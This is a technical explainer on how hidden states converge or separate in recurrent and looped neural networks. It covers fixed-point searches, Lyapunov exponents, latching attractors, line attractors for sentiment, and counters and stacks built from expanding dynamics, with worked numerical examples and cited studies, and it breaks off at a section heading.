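Running a model forwards finds attractors but almost never stops at a saddle point. Sussillo and Barak's search for states of zero speed can find both. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point then show which kind it is. In a continuous-time network, a fixed point attracts nearby states if all the eigenvalues at that point have negative real parts.

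An eigenvalue of exactly 1 at a fixed point does not determine whether nearby states converge to it or move away. For example, z → z − z³ and z → z + z³ both have slope 1 at the fixed point 0. Starting from 0.1, the first map moves slowly towards 0 and is still at about 0.02 after 1,000 steps, while the second moves away from 0 and passes 1 after a little over 50 steps.

The search also has to accept points where the state still moves slightly. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a point if the squared distance the state moves from it in one step is below 10⁻¹⁰, and groups solutions that lie close together. At that limit, the state moves 0.00001 per step, so at constant speed it would take 100,000 steps to travel a distance of 1. For a model that runs for 100 steps, such a point hardly differs from a true fixed point.

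Sussillo and Barak keep such slow points because the Jacobian can still describe the motion around them. This works only if a displacement has a larger effect than the drift. If the drift is 0.001 per step and the Jacobian multiplies displacements by 0.5, the displacement has to exceed 0.002. It also has to be small enough that the curvature of the update doesn't matter. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo applied this rule to their sentiment networks, starting the search from 10,000 hidden states the networks had visited.

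An approximate search for fixed points can't prove that it has found them all. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) tested one on a network with 17 fixed points. Given as much computation as an exact method needed, the search generally failed to find all 17. Failing to find a fixed point is therefore weak evidence of expansion. Even when a search does find one, the model's runs may not come near it.

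### Pushing along one direction

If one of these tests finds a direction in which states separate, we can push the state both ways along it and compare the results with pushes of the same size in random directions. Opposite pushes lead to different attractors if the direction crosses a basin boundary, while the effects of both pushes fade if the state contracts along it. Sussillo and Barak did this in their memory network by starting runs just to either side of each saddle point along its unstable direction, and the runs led to the attractors that store the memories.

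Repeating the push at every step is a different test from pushing once. If a map multiplies the state's component in some direction by μ and then adds a constant f, the component settles at f/(1 − μ), which is 2f for μ = 0.5 and 20f for μ = 0.95. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this calculation to explain repetitive text from diffusion models that refine text over many steps and receive their own previous estimate as input. The push accumulates most along the direction with the largest μ, even though the map contracts every gap. A steady push can therefore have a large effect even when the effect of a single push fades.

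A large perturbation may move the state somewhere it never goes in normal use, and the result is then weak evidence about how the model usually behaves. The direction should also be tested on different runs from those used to find it, since a direction chosen because it mattered in some runs will look important in them.

### Measurements that mislead

Researchers often compare successive states by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way. This cosine can rise toward 1 even when the states don't converge. For example, let h(t) = t·u + v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. As t grows, the cosine between successive states approaches 1, but the state still moves a distance of 1 at every step.

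| t | Cosine between h(t) and h(t + 1) | Length of the move | Move ÷ length of h(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.949 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.99996 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 1.0000 | 1 | 0.02 |

The cosine rises and the relative change falls because the state gets longer. Two runs with the same u but different v stay the same distance apart as their states get longer, so the cosine between them also approaches 1. If the next operation rescales the state to a fixed length, as normalisation layers do, it does shrink the difference between the runs. We therefore need to report lengths and angles separately. The ratios of successive step lengths used for CODI and COCONUT also follow only one run.

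A two-dimensional plot can hide the separation of states. Many plots show only the first two principal components, the directions in which the states vary most. Suppose two runs move together round a circle of radius 10 while a third coordinate differs by 0.01, and this difference doubles at each step. After six steps the gap has grown to 0.64, but the plot shows only the circle, so the two paths look identical. In the memory network, the input pulses moved the state in directions that the main plot left out, so Sussillo and Barak drew another plot to show them.

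**Different prompts.** If one prompt adds 1 to the halving map at every step and another adds −1, runs that start at 0 move apart, towards 2 and −2. Runs with the same prompt still converge, even from different starting states. The spread between prompts therefore measures how the state depends on the input. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* separates the effect of the input from that of the starting state by running ten starting states with each of two input sequences. In a stable network, the activity eventually depends on the input sequence but not on the starting state.

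**Eigenvalues.** Gaps between states can grow temporarily even when a map's eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude, and they can keep growing if the map changes from step to step. For example, the maps (x, y) → (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y) and (x, y) → (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y) both have eigenvalues of 0.5, and repeating either one brings every state to the origin. Alternating them makes most gaps grow about 4.5-fold every two steps, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0.75 per step. The map changes at each layer of a transformer and with each token a recurrent network reads, so for these models we need the singular values of the product of all the steps' Jacobians.

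**Directions that don't affect the output.** Under the map (x, y) → (0.5x, 2y), the states separate, but the answers converge if they depend only on x. Labovich calls a state a joint fixed point if another loop leaves the output unchanged, even though the hidden state may still move. Measuring the gaps in both the state and the output probabilities reveals when states separate but outputs converge. It can't show that the difference between the states is harmless, because a later step may move that difference into a direction that affects the output.

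### Controls

An untrained network is a necessary baseline because its states can converge or separate before any training. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* describes how large random networks of a standard kind settle at zero if their connections are weak and become chaotic if the connections are strong. Untrained looped models can also appear to converge. Only a difference from the untrained network is therefore evidence about what training did.

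Multiplying the same Jacobians in a random order shows whether growth depends on how consecutive steps line up. Alternating the two mirror-image maps above, with each applied twice, stretches some gaps about 20-fold, but applying one twice and then the other twice stretches no gap more than about 4-fold. One can also shuffle the moves of a single recorded path, add them up again and recompute the measure. For t·u + v, every order gives the same rising cosine, so the rise can't be evidence of a changing process.

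Jaca and colleagues compared the same pairs of runs using cosine distance and several measures of the distance between whole paths. The runs separated gradually under some measures and abruptly under others. They concluded that no single distance is the right one for hidden states.

One test is to run a model for more loops than it was trained with. A model trained with 16 loops may look settled at loop 16 because training rewarded a good answer there. Labovich selected his best looped models by their accuracy on hard problems after 500 loops, which penalises models that get worse with more loops.

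Running the code on a map whose Lyapunov exponent is known catches many mistakes. The doubling map, z → 2z mod 1, is a poor choice because each step discards one binary digit, so in 64-bit arithmetic a run from 0.1 reaches exactly 0 after 55 steps. The map z → 4z(1 − z) has the same exponent, ln 2, and avoids this problem in runs of ordinary length.

Vogt used the Lorenz system, three equations derived from a model of convection. Its exponents must add up to −13.667 per unit of time, and his estimates were within 0.16 of this at four settings of a parameter called ρ. But he also reports positive largest exponents at ρ = 16 and ρ = 5, where almost every run eventually settles at one of two fixed points. The eigenvalues at those points give largest long-run exponents of −0.31 and −0.93, respectively. The sum is the same at every state of the Lorenz system, so the estimated sum can be correct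 even when the estimated largest exponent has the wrong sign. The control has to check the largest exponent itself, with a run as long as the one used for the model.

### From observation to conclusion

| Observation | What we can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Every replay curve falls to the rounding floor | Nearby states converge on this input, for the nudges tried | Larger nudges, other inputs |
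| Replay curves rise in parallel, then flatten | Small differences grow exponentially over this span | Whether the runs later merge |
| Small nudges fade and larger ones don't | There is probably a basin boundary between those sizes | Its shape in other directions |
| The largest exponent is positive over a few steps | Some small differences grew | Long-run behaviour |
| It stays positive in longer runs, from several starts, and the states stay bounded | The motion is chaotic for at least that long | Whether it is a long transient |
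| All starts end in one state | Those starts share an attractor | Attractors with small basins |
| Starts end in several clusters that persist in longer runs | There are several attractors | Which ones the model reaches in use |
| All eigenvalues at a fixed point are below 1 in magnitude | The point attracts states close to it | The size of the basin, temporary growth |
| Some eigenvalues are above 1 and the rest below | It is a saddle point | Whether normal runs pass near it |
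| A push along one direction changes the answer, and random pushes of the same size don't | The answer is unusually sensitive to that direction | Whether it varies in normal use |
| Successive states have a cosine near 1 | They point in similar directions | Whether the state settles, whether nearby states converge |
| Outputs agree while states differ | The answer is stable for now | Whether the difference matters later |

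## What converging states allow a model to compute

If all of a recurrent network's states converge as it reads text, the influence of each token fades. If states converge only with others in the same region, the network can keep a fact indefinitely, and the convergence protects that fact from errors.

### One basin and a fading memory

Miller and Hardt (2019), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, call a recurrent network stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that

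‖F(h, x) − F(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖

for every pair of hidden states h and h′ and every token x. This is global contraction, with one λ that holds for all tokens.

Suppose two runs read different texts and then the same k tokens. If their states are a distance d apart when the shared tokens begin, and each shared token multiplies that distance by at most λ, the states end at most λᵏd apart. With λ = 0.9 and d = 1, this bound first falls below 0.01 after 44 shared tokens.

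We can bound d without knowing the texts. Suppose that a token can move the state by at most b, and that a state of zero stays at zero when the input is zero. The length of the state after each token is then at most λ times its previous length plus b, so a run that starts at zero never gets farther from zero than b/(1 − λ). Now compare the full run with one that starts from zero only k tokens before the end. The final states differ by at most λᵏb/(1 − λ), which is no more than ε once

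k ≥ ln(b / ((1 − λ)ε)) ÷ ln(1/λ).

For b = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 66 tokens if λ = 0.9 and 917 if λ = 0.99. A network that uses only a fixed window of recent tokens can therefore approximate a contracting network, but the window must be long when λ is close to 1.

The two networks' answers also agree, as long as the answer doesn't depend too sharply on the state. The map z → 0.5z + 0.5u, where each token u is 0 or 1, shows why this condition matters. Each step halves the gap between any two states that read the same token, yet in exact arithmetic the state records the whole input as binary digits, with the latest token first. For example, reading 1, 1, 0 from z = 0 gives 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. But a token read 20 steps earlier changes the state by only about 0.0000005. A little noise destroys that difference, and the model could use it only if a later step expanded it.

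Training has the same limit. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and in a contracting network the part of this signal that comes from more than k tokens back shrinks roughly as kλᵏ. Miller and Hardt prove that the full network and the windowed one make nearly the same predictions after N training updates if k grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. Their proof requires the update size to fall as 1/t, where t is the number of updates so far. Many practitioners reduce it more slowly, and Miller and Hardt found examples where the bound fails with larger updates.

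Ordinary training doesn't make a network contract, so Miller and Hardt tested how much requiring contraction hurts performance. They trained plain recurrent networks and LSTMs, whose gates control what the state keeps, on four tasks. They then retrained the best networks, adjusting the weights after every update to meet a condition for contraction.

| Task and measure | Plain, unconstrained | Plain, contracting | LSTM, unconstrained | LSTM, contracting |
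|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next notes in Bach chorales (negative log-likelihood, lower is better) | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Labelling words in airline queries (F1 score, higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Next word (perplexity, lower is better) | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Next character (bits per character, lower is better) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The constraint barely hurt the plain networks, but it made the LSTMs much worse at predicting text. Miller and Hardt argue that this difference is illusory, because the unconstrained LSTMs also contract on real text. They searched for the pairs of states that these LSTMs separate most and found that the distance between them shrank over about 80 characters, or about 100 words in the word-level model. But a search can miss the worst pair, and distances that shrink over 80 characters may still grow over one or ten. The LSTMs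 may therefore benefit from expansion over short spans without retaining information for long. The music task gave some evidence for this. On short sequences, the best plain networks could multiply the distance between states by up to about 3.5 per step, and their advantage disappeared on longer sequences.

Miller and Hardt point out that if contracting and unconstrained networks score equally well, either the task doesn't need long memory or neither network has it.

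### Several basins and a lasting fact

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, designed a task that needs long memory. The first few inputs determine the class of a sequence, the remaining inputs are noise, and the network has to output the class at the end. A single neuron can do this with the update z → tanh(wz + u), where u is the input and w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself.

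If w is above 1, the neuron has two attractors when there is no input. With w = 2, the neuron is the map tanh(2z), whose attractors are near 0.96 and −0.96, and the sign of the state can store the class. An input below a critical size can't change the sign, however long it lasts. For w = 2, the critical size is 0.53. From −0.96, a constant input of 0.5 moves the state only to about −0.80, and the state returns to −0.96 when the input stops. An input of 0.6 makes the state positive after 12 steps, 1.0 after three and 2.0 after one. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of storage latching.

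Latching makes training harder. Near the attractor, each step multiplies a small change in the state by 0.17, so after ten steps only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the change is left. Bengio and colleagues prove more generally that if the state stays in the part of a basin where small differences shrink over any number of steps, the derivative of the current state with respect to an early one goes to zero as the number of steps between them grows. Elsewhere in the basin, small differences can grow, and noise may push the state into the wrong basin. For attractors whose Jacobian eigenvalues are all below 1 in magnitude, which they call hyperbolic, a network therefore either is vulnerable to noise or has vanishing gradients.

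The derivative of a later state with respect to an early state can vanish while the memory stays intact, because a tiny change in the early state doesn't move it across the basin boundary. Gradient descent uses only the effect of tiny changes, so it gets almost no signal that an early input should have put the state in the other basin.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network in two parts, A and B, where A has to detect an event and B has to store it. Until B can store anything, A's output hardly affects the final error. Once B stores reliably, the gradient that reaches A vanishes. On the one-neuron task, gradient descent rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the sequences were long. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the weights without using gradients, did well on this task and two others but took at least ten times as much training. The neuron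 could therefore store the class, but suitable weights were hard to find.

In *Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks*, Johnston, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained more than 40,000 recurrent networks. They found evidence against the wider belief, which grew out of this result, that vanishing or exploding gradients during training lead to poor learning of long-term dependencies. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a large effect on whether a network learned them. This doesn't contradict the 1994 theorem, which assumes that the network stores information in hyperbolic attractors. They conclude that recurrent networks can learn other kinds of dynamics, so the theorem may not describe how memory works in many trained networks.

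### From one fact to a finite automaton

The latching neuron stores a fact, but many tasks also require the stored fact to be updated at each token. The standard model of this is a finite automaton, which is always in one of a fixed number of categories. Each token moves it to a category that depends only on the current category and the token. To track whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s, an automaton needs two categories. A 1 switches between them and a 0 leaves the category unchanged.

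*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) proves that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation has to organise its states to mimic the smallest automaton that can do the same. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on these networks, the result concerns robust computation, meaning computation that tolerates noise. Each automaton state then needs its own region of network states. These regions don't overlap, and each has some volume, so a slightly displaced network state still represents the same automaton state. Each token has to send every network state in one region into the region for the next automaton state.

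The theorem also links automata to attractors. In the even-or-odd automaton, reading a 0 leaves the category unchanged, and such a transition is called a loop. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) reports that Casey proved every loop requires an attracting set in the network's state space. When the network reads a run of 0s, its states therefore approach one attracting set if the count of 1s is even and another if it is odd.

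Noise also limits how many categories a network can have. Suppose the state is a number between −1 and 1 and noise can shift it by up to 0.05 either way at each step. Each region then has to be at least 0.1 wide, so at most 20 fit. More dimensions make room for many more regions, but the number stays finite as long as the states are bounded. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (Maass and Orponen, 1996) proves that arbitrarily small noise reduces such networks to finite automata. Casey stated a similar result in 1996 and corrected its proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Counting without limit needs infinitely many categories, so a bounded network can't do it reliably under noise.

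A network with noise can still imitate every finite automaton if the noise is small and never exceeds a fixed limit. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, showed that a network with Gaussian noise, which has no limit, cannot imitate most of them. For example, no choice of weights lets such a network reliably recognise strings that begin with 0, because for long strings only the last r symbols can matter, for some fixed r. Noise has a small chance at each step of replacing the state with one that doesn't depend on the previous state, and over enough steps this erases the effect of the first symbol. This can take a very long time. If noise flips a stored bit with a probability of one in a million per token, the network's advantage over guessing halves about every 350,000 tokens.

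*State dependent computation using coupled recurrent networks* (2008) describes a hand-built network that runs an automaton with four categories. When processing strings of four symbols, the network tolerated output noise equal to 8% of its normal activity. Noise did not accumulate, because each step restored the signal.

### A line of attractors that adds up evidence

To judge the sentiment of a review, a network needs a running total of the evidence, because several complaints can outweigh earlier words such as "great" and "delicious". A few separate attractors can hold this total only coarsely. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* that trained networks store it as a position along a line of nearly fixed points.

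"Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics" describes four kinds of recurrent network trained to classify text as positive or negative, using Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and single sentences from film reviews. A search with the input set to zero found about 500 fixed points in each network. They lay close to a curve whose main direction lined up with the weights that turn the final state into an answer. When an LSTM started from a state randomly chosen from those it normally visits and received no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps.

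They then computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues at the fixed points. Almost all were well below 1, so most differences between states faded quickly. In the Yelp LSTM, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, so a difference along it shrinks to 37% of its size over that many tokens. The next two had time constants of about 100. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a difference along the slowest direction keeps 84% of its size, and differences along the next two keep 17%.

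The slowest direction ran along the line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state one way along it, words such as "horrible" pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. The networks were therefore mostly counting positive and negative words. Consistent with this, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on the Yelp test reviews, against 95.8% for the best recurrent network, and beat all four recurrent networks on IMDB.

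The line of nearly fixed points doesn't fully explain how these networks work. The plain recurrent network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. For the Yelp LSTM, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the update with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% per step, but it accumulated, and the approximate network classified reviews much worse. The line also can't explain how a network handles "not bad". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo studied this with an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. The trained network again had a line of nearly fixed points, but it also had directions along which changes to the state decay quickly, and it used these for the effects of the two words.

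To distinguish more than two classes, the network needs more than one total. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the attractors for N classes form a shape with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

Gradients shrink very little along the line because the eigenvalue there is about 0.999, so the line avoids the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues described. However, the network corrects only errors that move the state off the line, not errors along it. If each word adds a random error of about 0.1 along the line, the total error after 175 words is about 1.3. This does little harm if the evidence in a review adds up to much more than that.

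### Parity and the merging of states

Small errors matter much more when a single token can reverse the answer. In the parity task, a network reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. It can solve the task by applying tanh(2z) to its state z for each 0 and −tanh(2z) for each 1, with a positive state meaning "even". The table shows three runs that read 1, 0, 1, 1. Runs A and B start from positive states, and run C starts from a negative one.

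| Token read | Run A | Run B | Run C | Gap, A to B | Gap, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.900 | 0.500 | −0.900 | 0.400 | 1.800 |
| 1 | −0.947 | −0.762 | 0.947 | 0.185 | 1.894 |
| 0 | −0.956 | −0.909 | 0.956 | 0.046 | 1.911 |
| 1 | 0.957 | 0.949 | −0.957 | 0.009 | 1.914 |
| 1 | −0.957 | −0.956 | 0.957 | 0.001 | 1.915 |

The gap between A and B, which have the same parity, almost disappears, while the gap between A and C doesn't shrink. Errors of up to 0.26 after every token never change the answer, because the next update removes most of each error. We could also solve parity by leaving z unchanged for each 0 and flipping its sign for each 1, which preserves every gap. Starting from z = 1, this is correct on every string if the arithmetic is exact. But if each token moves the state 0.001 closer to zero, the answer is lost after 1,000 tokens. A test on strings of ten tokens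 wouldn't distinguish the two solutions.

To be reliable, a symbolic step has to shrink the differences between states that mean the same thing and keep different categories far enough apart that their regions don't overlap. It doesn't have to preserve the exact distances between categories.

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied how training produces such a solution. They trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all parity strings of up to ten digits. It then answered correctly on much longer strings, in tests of up to 10,000 digits. To follow what changed, they extracted an automaton from the network after each pass through the training data. Every string led to a hidden state, and if two strings led to the same one, they counted as one category.

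Early in training, the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every string, so the network had in effect memorised the answers. When the training error reached zero, branches began to merge, and eventually every transition led to an existing category. Longer strings could then only revisit those categories, and the error fell for all lengths at once.

Two categories can merge safely only if they require the same output now and after every possible continuation. Parity is a simple case because any two strings that require the same output now also do so after any shared continuation. If the task is instead to say whether the number of 1s is divisible by three, the answer is "no" after one 1 and after two, but after another 1 the answers become "no" and "yes". The states for these two histories must stay separate even though their current outputs are the same. In the parity network,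 103,460 pairs of states merged, and the states in every pair had the same future outputs.

Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why gradient descent merges states even though merging is not an explicit goal. Suppose two nearby states need the same output and only one produces it. Moving the other state towards it also moves that state's output towards the correct answer, so reducing the error pulls the two together. In their simplified model, the states of two histories merge only if the outputs agree after every continuation and C < N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ. C is a constant that depends on the network's design, N is the number of continuations in the training data, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter history. G is the factor, below 1, by which each token shrinks distances before training. A smaller G makes merging easier because the states of long strings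 start closer together. Consistent with this, in experiments with too little data or large initial weights, the network fitted the training strings but was no better than chance on strings of length 100.

The merging develops over the course of training and shows that different histories lead to the same state, but not that the network corrects a disturbance. The tests on 10,000 digits don't fully settle whether it does, because rounding errors may be too small to add up to a wrong answer over that length. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) provides separate evidence of correction. In its experiments, noise during training led networks to form distinct clusters of states. The networks always recovered from small displacements of these states, and they stayed accurate on sequences several orders of magnitude longer than those in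 training.

Van Rossem and Saxe got similar results with tasks defined by random automata. The final parity network still had far more than the two categories it needs, because many pairs that could have merged never did. The results carried over less well to transformers. A small transformer they trained on modular subtraction showed merging in its attention patterns but no clear merging in its hidden states.

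### What convergence discards

A network whose states converge loses information about its input. Once two runs in the same basin have merged, later steps can't recover which history led there. The network can still reason over long inputs if its state keeps the information it will need later. The parity network reduces 10,000 digits to one bit, which is enough to compute the parity of the string however it continues, but not to identify the third digit.

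How much a converging network can remember depends on how many attractors it has. The memory network that Sussillo and Barak analysed had eight and stored three bits. In principle, 100 independent latching neurons would have 2¹⁰⁰ attractors and store 100 bits, and small errors in each neuron would still decay to zero. A globally contracting network has only one trajectory to converge to, so it forgets anything far enough in the past.

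The objection is strongest when it's impossible to predict which details the network will need. Training a network to judge the sentiment of a review does little to make it retain the restaurant's name, so it couldn't answer a later question about the name from its state. More attractors help only if the network's training has already required it to retain names. A model that can look at the input again avoids the problem because its state doesn't have to hold every detail. This is one reason some looped models receive the text on every loop.

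## What separating states allow a model to compute

A network can store a fact as a tiny difference between states, rather than in an attractor, and enlarge that difference when the computation requires the fact. Enlarging it requires expanding dynamics, and the oldest worked example is counting.

### Counting by halving and doubling

Every string in the language aⁿbⁿ is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb. No finite automaton can recognise all these strings, because it would need a separate category for every possible number of a's. A single number can do it. Start at z = 1, halve z for each a and double it for each b. On aaabbb the state goes to 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and finally 1. It returns to 1 when the number of b's matches the number of a's. One b earlier it is 0.5, so a threshold at 0.75 marks the end of the string. (A complete recogniser also needs one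 stored bit, to reject an a that comes after a b.)

If the state is a single number between 0 and 1, any such counter has to expand. If it must keep 1,000 counts apart, at least two of the 1,000 states lie within about 0.001 of each other. But after some number of b's, one of the two strings is complete and the other isn't, so the b's must push the two states apart until they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

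### What trained networks did

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 recurrent networks, each with two hidden units, to predict the next letter in a stream of aⁿbⁿ strings with n up to 11. The position of the first b in each string can't be predicted, but every letter after it can, up to and including the a that starts the next string. A network must keep count to predict this a correctly. After two million letters, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. The rest had learned only to predict the letter they had just read.

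Wiles and Elman found that both hidden units oscillated, though they had expected one unit's activity to rise steadily with the number of a's. While the network read a's, one unit jumped back and forth across a fixed point, getting closer to it with each jump. At the first b, the other unit started to oscillate away from a different fixed point, and it crossed the output threshold after the right number of b's. They compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

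Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, worked out when such a network counts correctly. As Bodén and Blair (2001), in *Learning the dynamics of embedded clauses*, recount, reading a's draws the state towards an attractor, and reading b's drives it away from a saddle point. Two conditions have to hold:

- The largest eigenvalues of the two maps must be reciprocal in size. In practice they are about −0.7 for a and −1.4 for b, so each b undoes one a. The minus signs produce the oscillation.
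- The attractor for a must lie on the line along which the saddle point draws states in. The first b then carries the state almost straight to the saddle point. What remains is a small displacement off the line, which encodes n and which every further b enlarges.

Bodén and Blair tested these conditions in a different kind of network, which multiplies the input by the state. About 150 of their 1,200 networks learned all strings up to n = 10, and about 80% of those counted by oscillating. In a sample of 60, the eigenvalues averaged −0.68 and −1.42, and their product averaged 0.96. After further training, each network's best result averaged n = 18.9, with a maximum of 29. In another 15% or so, the state spiralled in towards a fixed point on a's and out again on b's, and the best results averaged only 12.6. In the remaining networks, the state moved steadily in one direction, and these networks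 generalised poorly.

A single step can expand the state along one direction and contract it along another. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes a network with two state units that learned aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the language of strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. While the network reads b's, its state expands along one direction (eigenvalue −1.42), which counts down the a's, and contracts along another (−0.76), which counts up the b's. As the network then reads c's, it expands this second count (−1.34).

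A finite automaton with 22 states could accept exactly the strings up to n = 10, so success on the training strings alone wouldn't show that a network counts. Wiles and colleagues base their argument on the longer strings, which an automaton built for the training set would reject.

### The price of a small error

Suppose noise or rounding shifts the state by −0.001 just after the last a. Each b doubles this error along with the count.

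| n | Correct state after the last a | Error after n b's | State after n b's | Above 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | −0.008 | 0.992 | yes |
| 7 | 0.0078 | −0.128 | 0.872 | yes |
| 8 | 0.0039 | −0.256 | 0.744 | no |
| 10 | 0.00098 | −1.024 | −0.024 | no |

At n = 8 the counter misses the end of the string. At n = 10 the error is larger than the value that stores the count, so the state is on the wrong side of 0 and no number of b's will bring it to the threshold. Making the error a thousand times smaller raises the largest n the counter can handle by only about ten.

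Slower expansion helps up to a point. If every letter adds an error of up to 0.001, halving and doubling works up to n = 6. Multiplying by 0.9 for each a and dividing by 0.9 for each b, with the threshold moved to 0.95, works up to n = 12. With a factor of 0.95, the limit falls to 9 because the last two states are too close together to tell apart reliably.

Other counters don't need exponential expansion at all. The table gives three, each with the single error of −0.001 after the last a.

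| Update for a | Update for b | Growth of the error over n b's | First n that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| z/2 | 2z | 2ⁿ | 8 |
| z/(1 + z) | z/(1 − z) | about (n + 1)² | 18 |
| z + 1 | z − 1 | none | never |

The middle counter also starts at 1 and uses the threshold 0.75, but after n a's its state is 1/(n + 1), so the counts lie less densely near 0. The last counter starts at 0 and never amplifies an error, but its state grows without limit. An LSTM's memory cell can count this way because nothing confines it to a fixed range. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), LSTMs with a single hidden unit learned to match brackets of one kind with perfect accuracy, and they generalised far beyond the lengths in their training data. Counting in a bounded state therefore requires expansion, which a network with an unbounded neutral direction can avoid.

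### A stack in the digits of a number

A counter tracks how many symbols a model has read, but matching several kinds of bracket also requires their order. Programs usually track that order with a stack, a list in which only the top item can be added (pushed) or removed (popped). Siegelmann and Sontag, whose construction Bodén and Blair summarise, stored a stack of 0s and 1s in one number between 0 and 1. They wrote the number in base 4 with the top item first, using the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1.

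- To push the bit s, replace z with z/4 + (2s + 1)/4.
- To read the top, check where z lies. It is 0 for an empty stack, between 0.25 and 0.5 if the top is 0, and at least 0.75 if the top is 1.
- To pop the bit s, replace z with 4z − (2s + 1).

Pushing 1, 0 and 1 onto an empty stack gives the states 0.75, 0.4375 and 0.859375 in turn. The last state is above 0.75, so the top symbol is 1, and popping it gives 4 × 0.859375 − 3 = 0.4375, the state before the last push. Pushing the same symbol onto two stacks divides the difference between their states by four, and popping it multiplies that difference by four. The counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol.

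Two such stacks can act as the two halves of a Turing machine's tape, one on each side of the current position. With rational weights and exact arithmetic, a recurrent network can therefore carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Finite precision limits this, as it limits counting. The gaps between the ranges for an empty stack, a 0 and a 1 leave room for reading errors of up to 0.125. An initial error of 0.001 grows to 0.064 after three pops and 0.256 after four, so only the top four items can be read reliably. In 64-bit arithmetic, one number holds about 26 items.

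Wiles and colleagues conclude that precision is a better measure than memory for ranking such networks, and they point to Moore (1998), who studied the classes of languages that dynamical systems can recognise. Maass and Orponen proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces a bounded network to a finite automaton, but Wiles and colleagues argue that a more powerful model can still be the more useful description. A computer with finite memory is also strictly a finite automaton, yet it is more useful to describe it as a Turing machine with limited resources. The network's errors become gradually more likely on longer inputs, whereas a computer works perfectly until its memory runs out.

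Training a network to implement a stack is harder than constructing one by hand. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) trained a network on a simple palindrome language, and it learned to keep separate counts for different symbols. Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks from random starting weights on balanced brackets of one kind, and all of them failed. When training started from the weights of networks that had already learned aⁿbⁿ, 11 of 40 networks in the best configurations passed a first test of 20 strings. On 100 further strings, the oscillating networks got an average of 78 right and the spiralling ones 52. Every recurrent model in the LSTM counting experiments failed to learn balanced brackets of two kinds, which need a true stack.

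### Signal and noise grow together

A positive Lyapunov exponent amplifies differences that were too small to read until they are readable, but it doesn't add information about the input. For example, the doubling map on the circle discards the state's first binary digit at each step, so reading that digit before every step reveals the starting state one digit at a time. If only the first ten digits came from the input and the rest are noise, every reading from the eleventh on is noise, and the dynamics alone don't show where the change happens.

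With noise of size ε, a readable difference of size δ and an exponent λ, noise alone becomes readable after about

T = ln(δ/ε) ÷ λ steps.

For the doubling counter, δ = 0.25, ε = 0.001 and λ = 0.69 give T = 8, which agrees with the first failure at n = 8.

Amplifying a small difference between states protects it from noise that enters later. Suppose two states differ by 0.002, each may be off by 0.0005, and the part of the model that reads the state makes errors of up to 0.05. Reading the state directly is unreliable, because each state lies only 0.001 from the midpoint between them. After seven doublings, each lies 0.128 from the midpoint. The error in the state has grown to 0.064, and adding the reading error gives 0.114, so the reading is now reliable. Amplification doesn't help when noise already in the state hides the difference, because both grow by the same factor.

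A model can make a weak clue decisive by amplifying small differences in its state for a few steps and then settling, as repeated application of tanh(2z) does. Because the state settles, the model doesn't carry the clue's noise forward indefinitely.

### Training an expanding network

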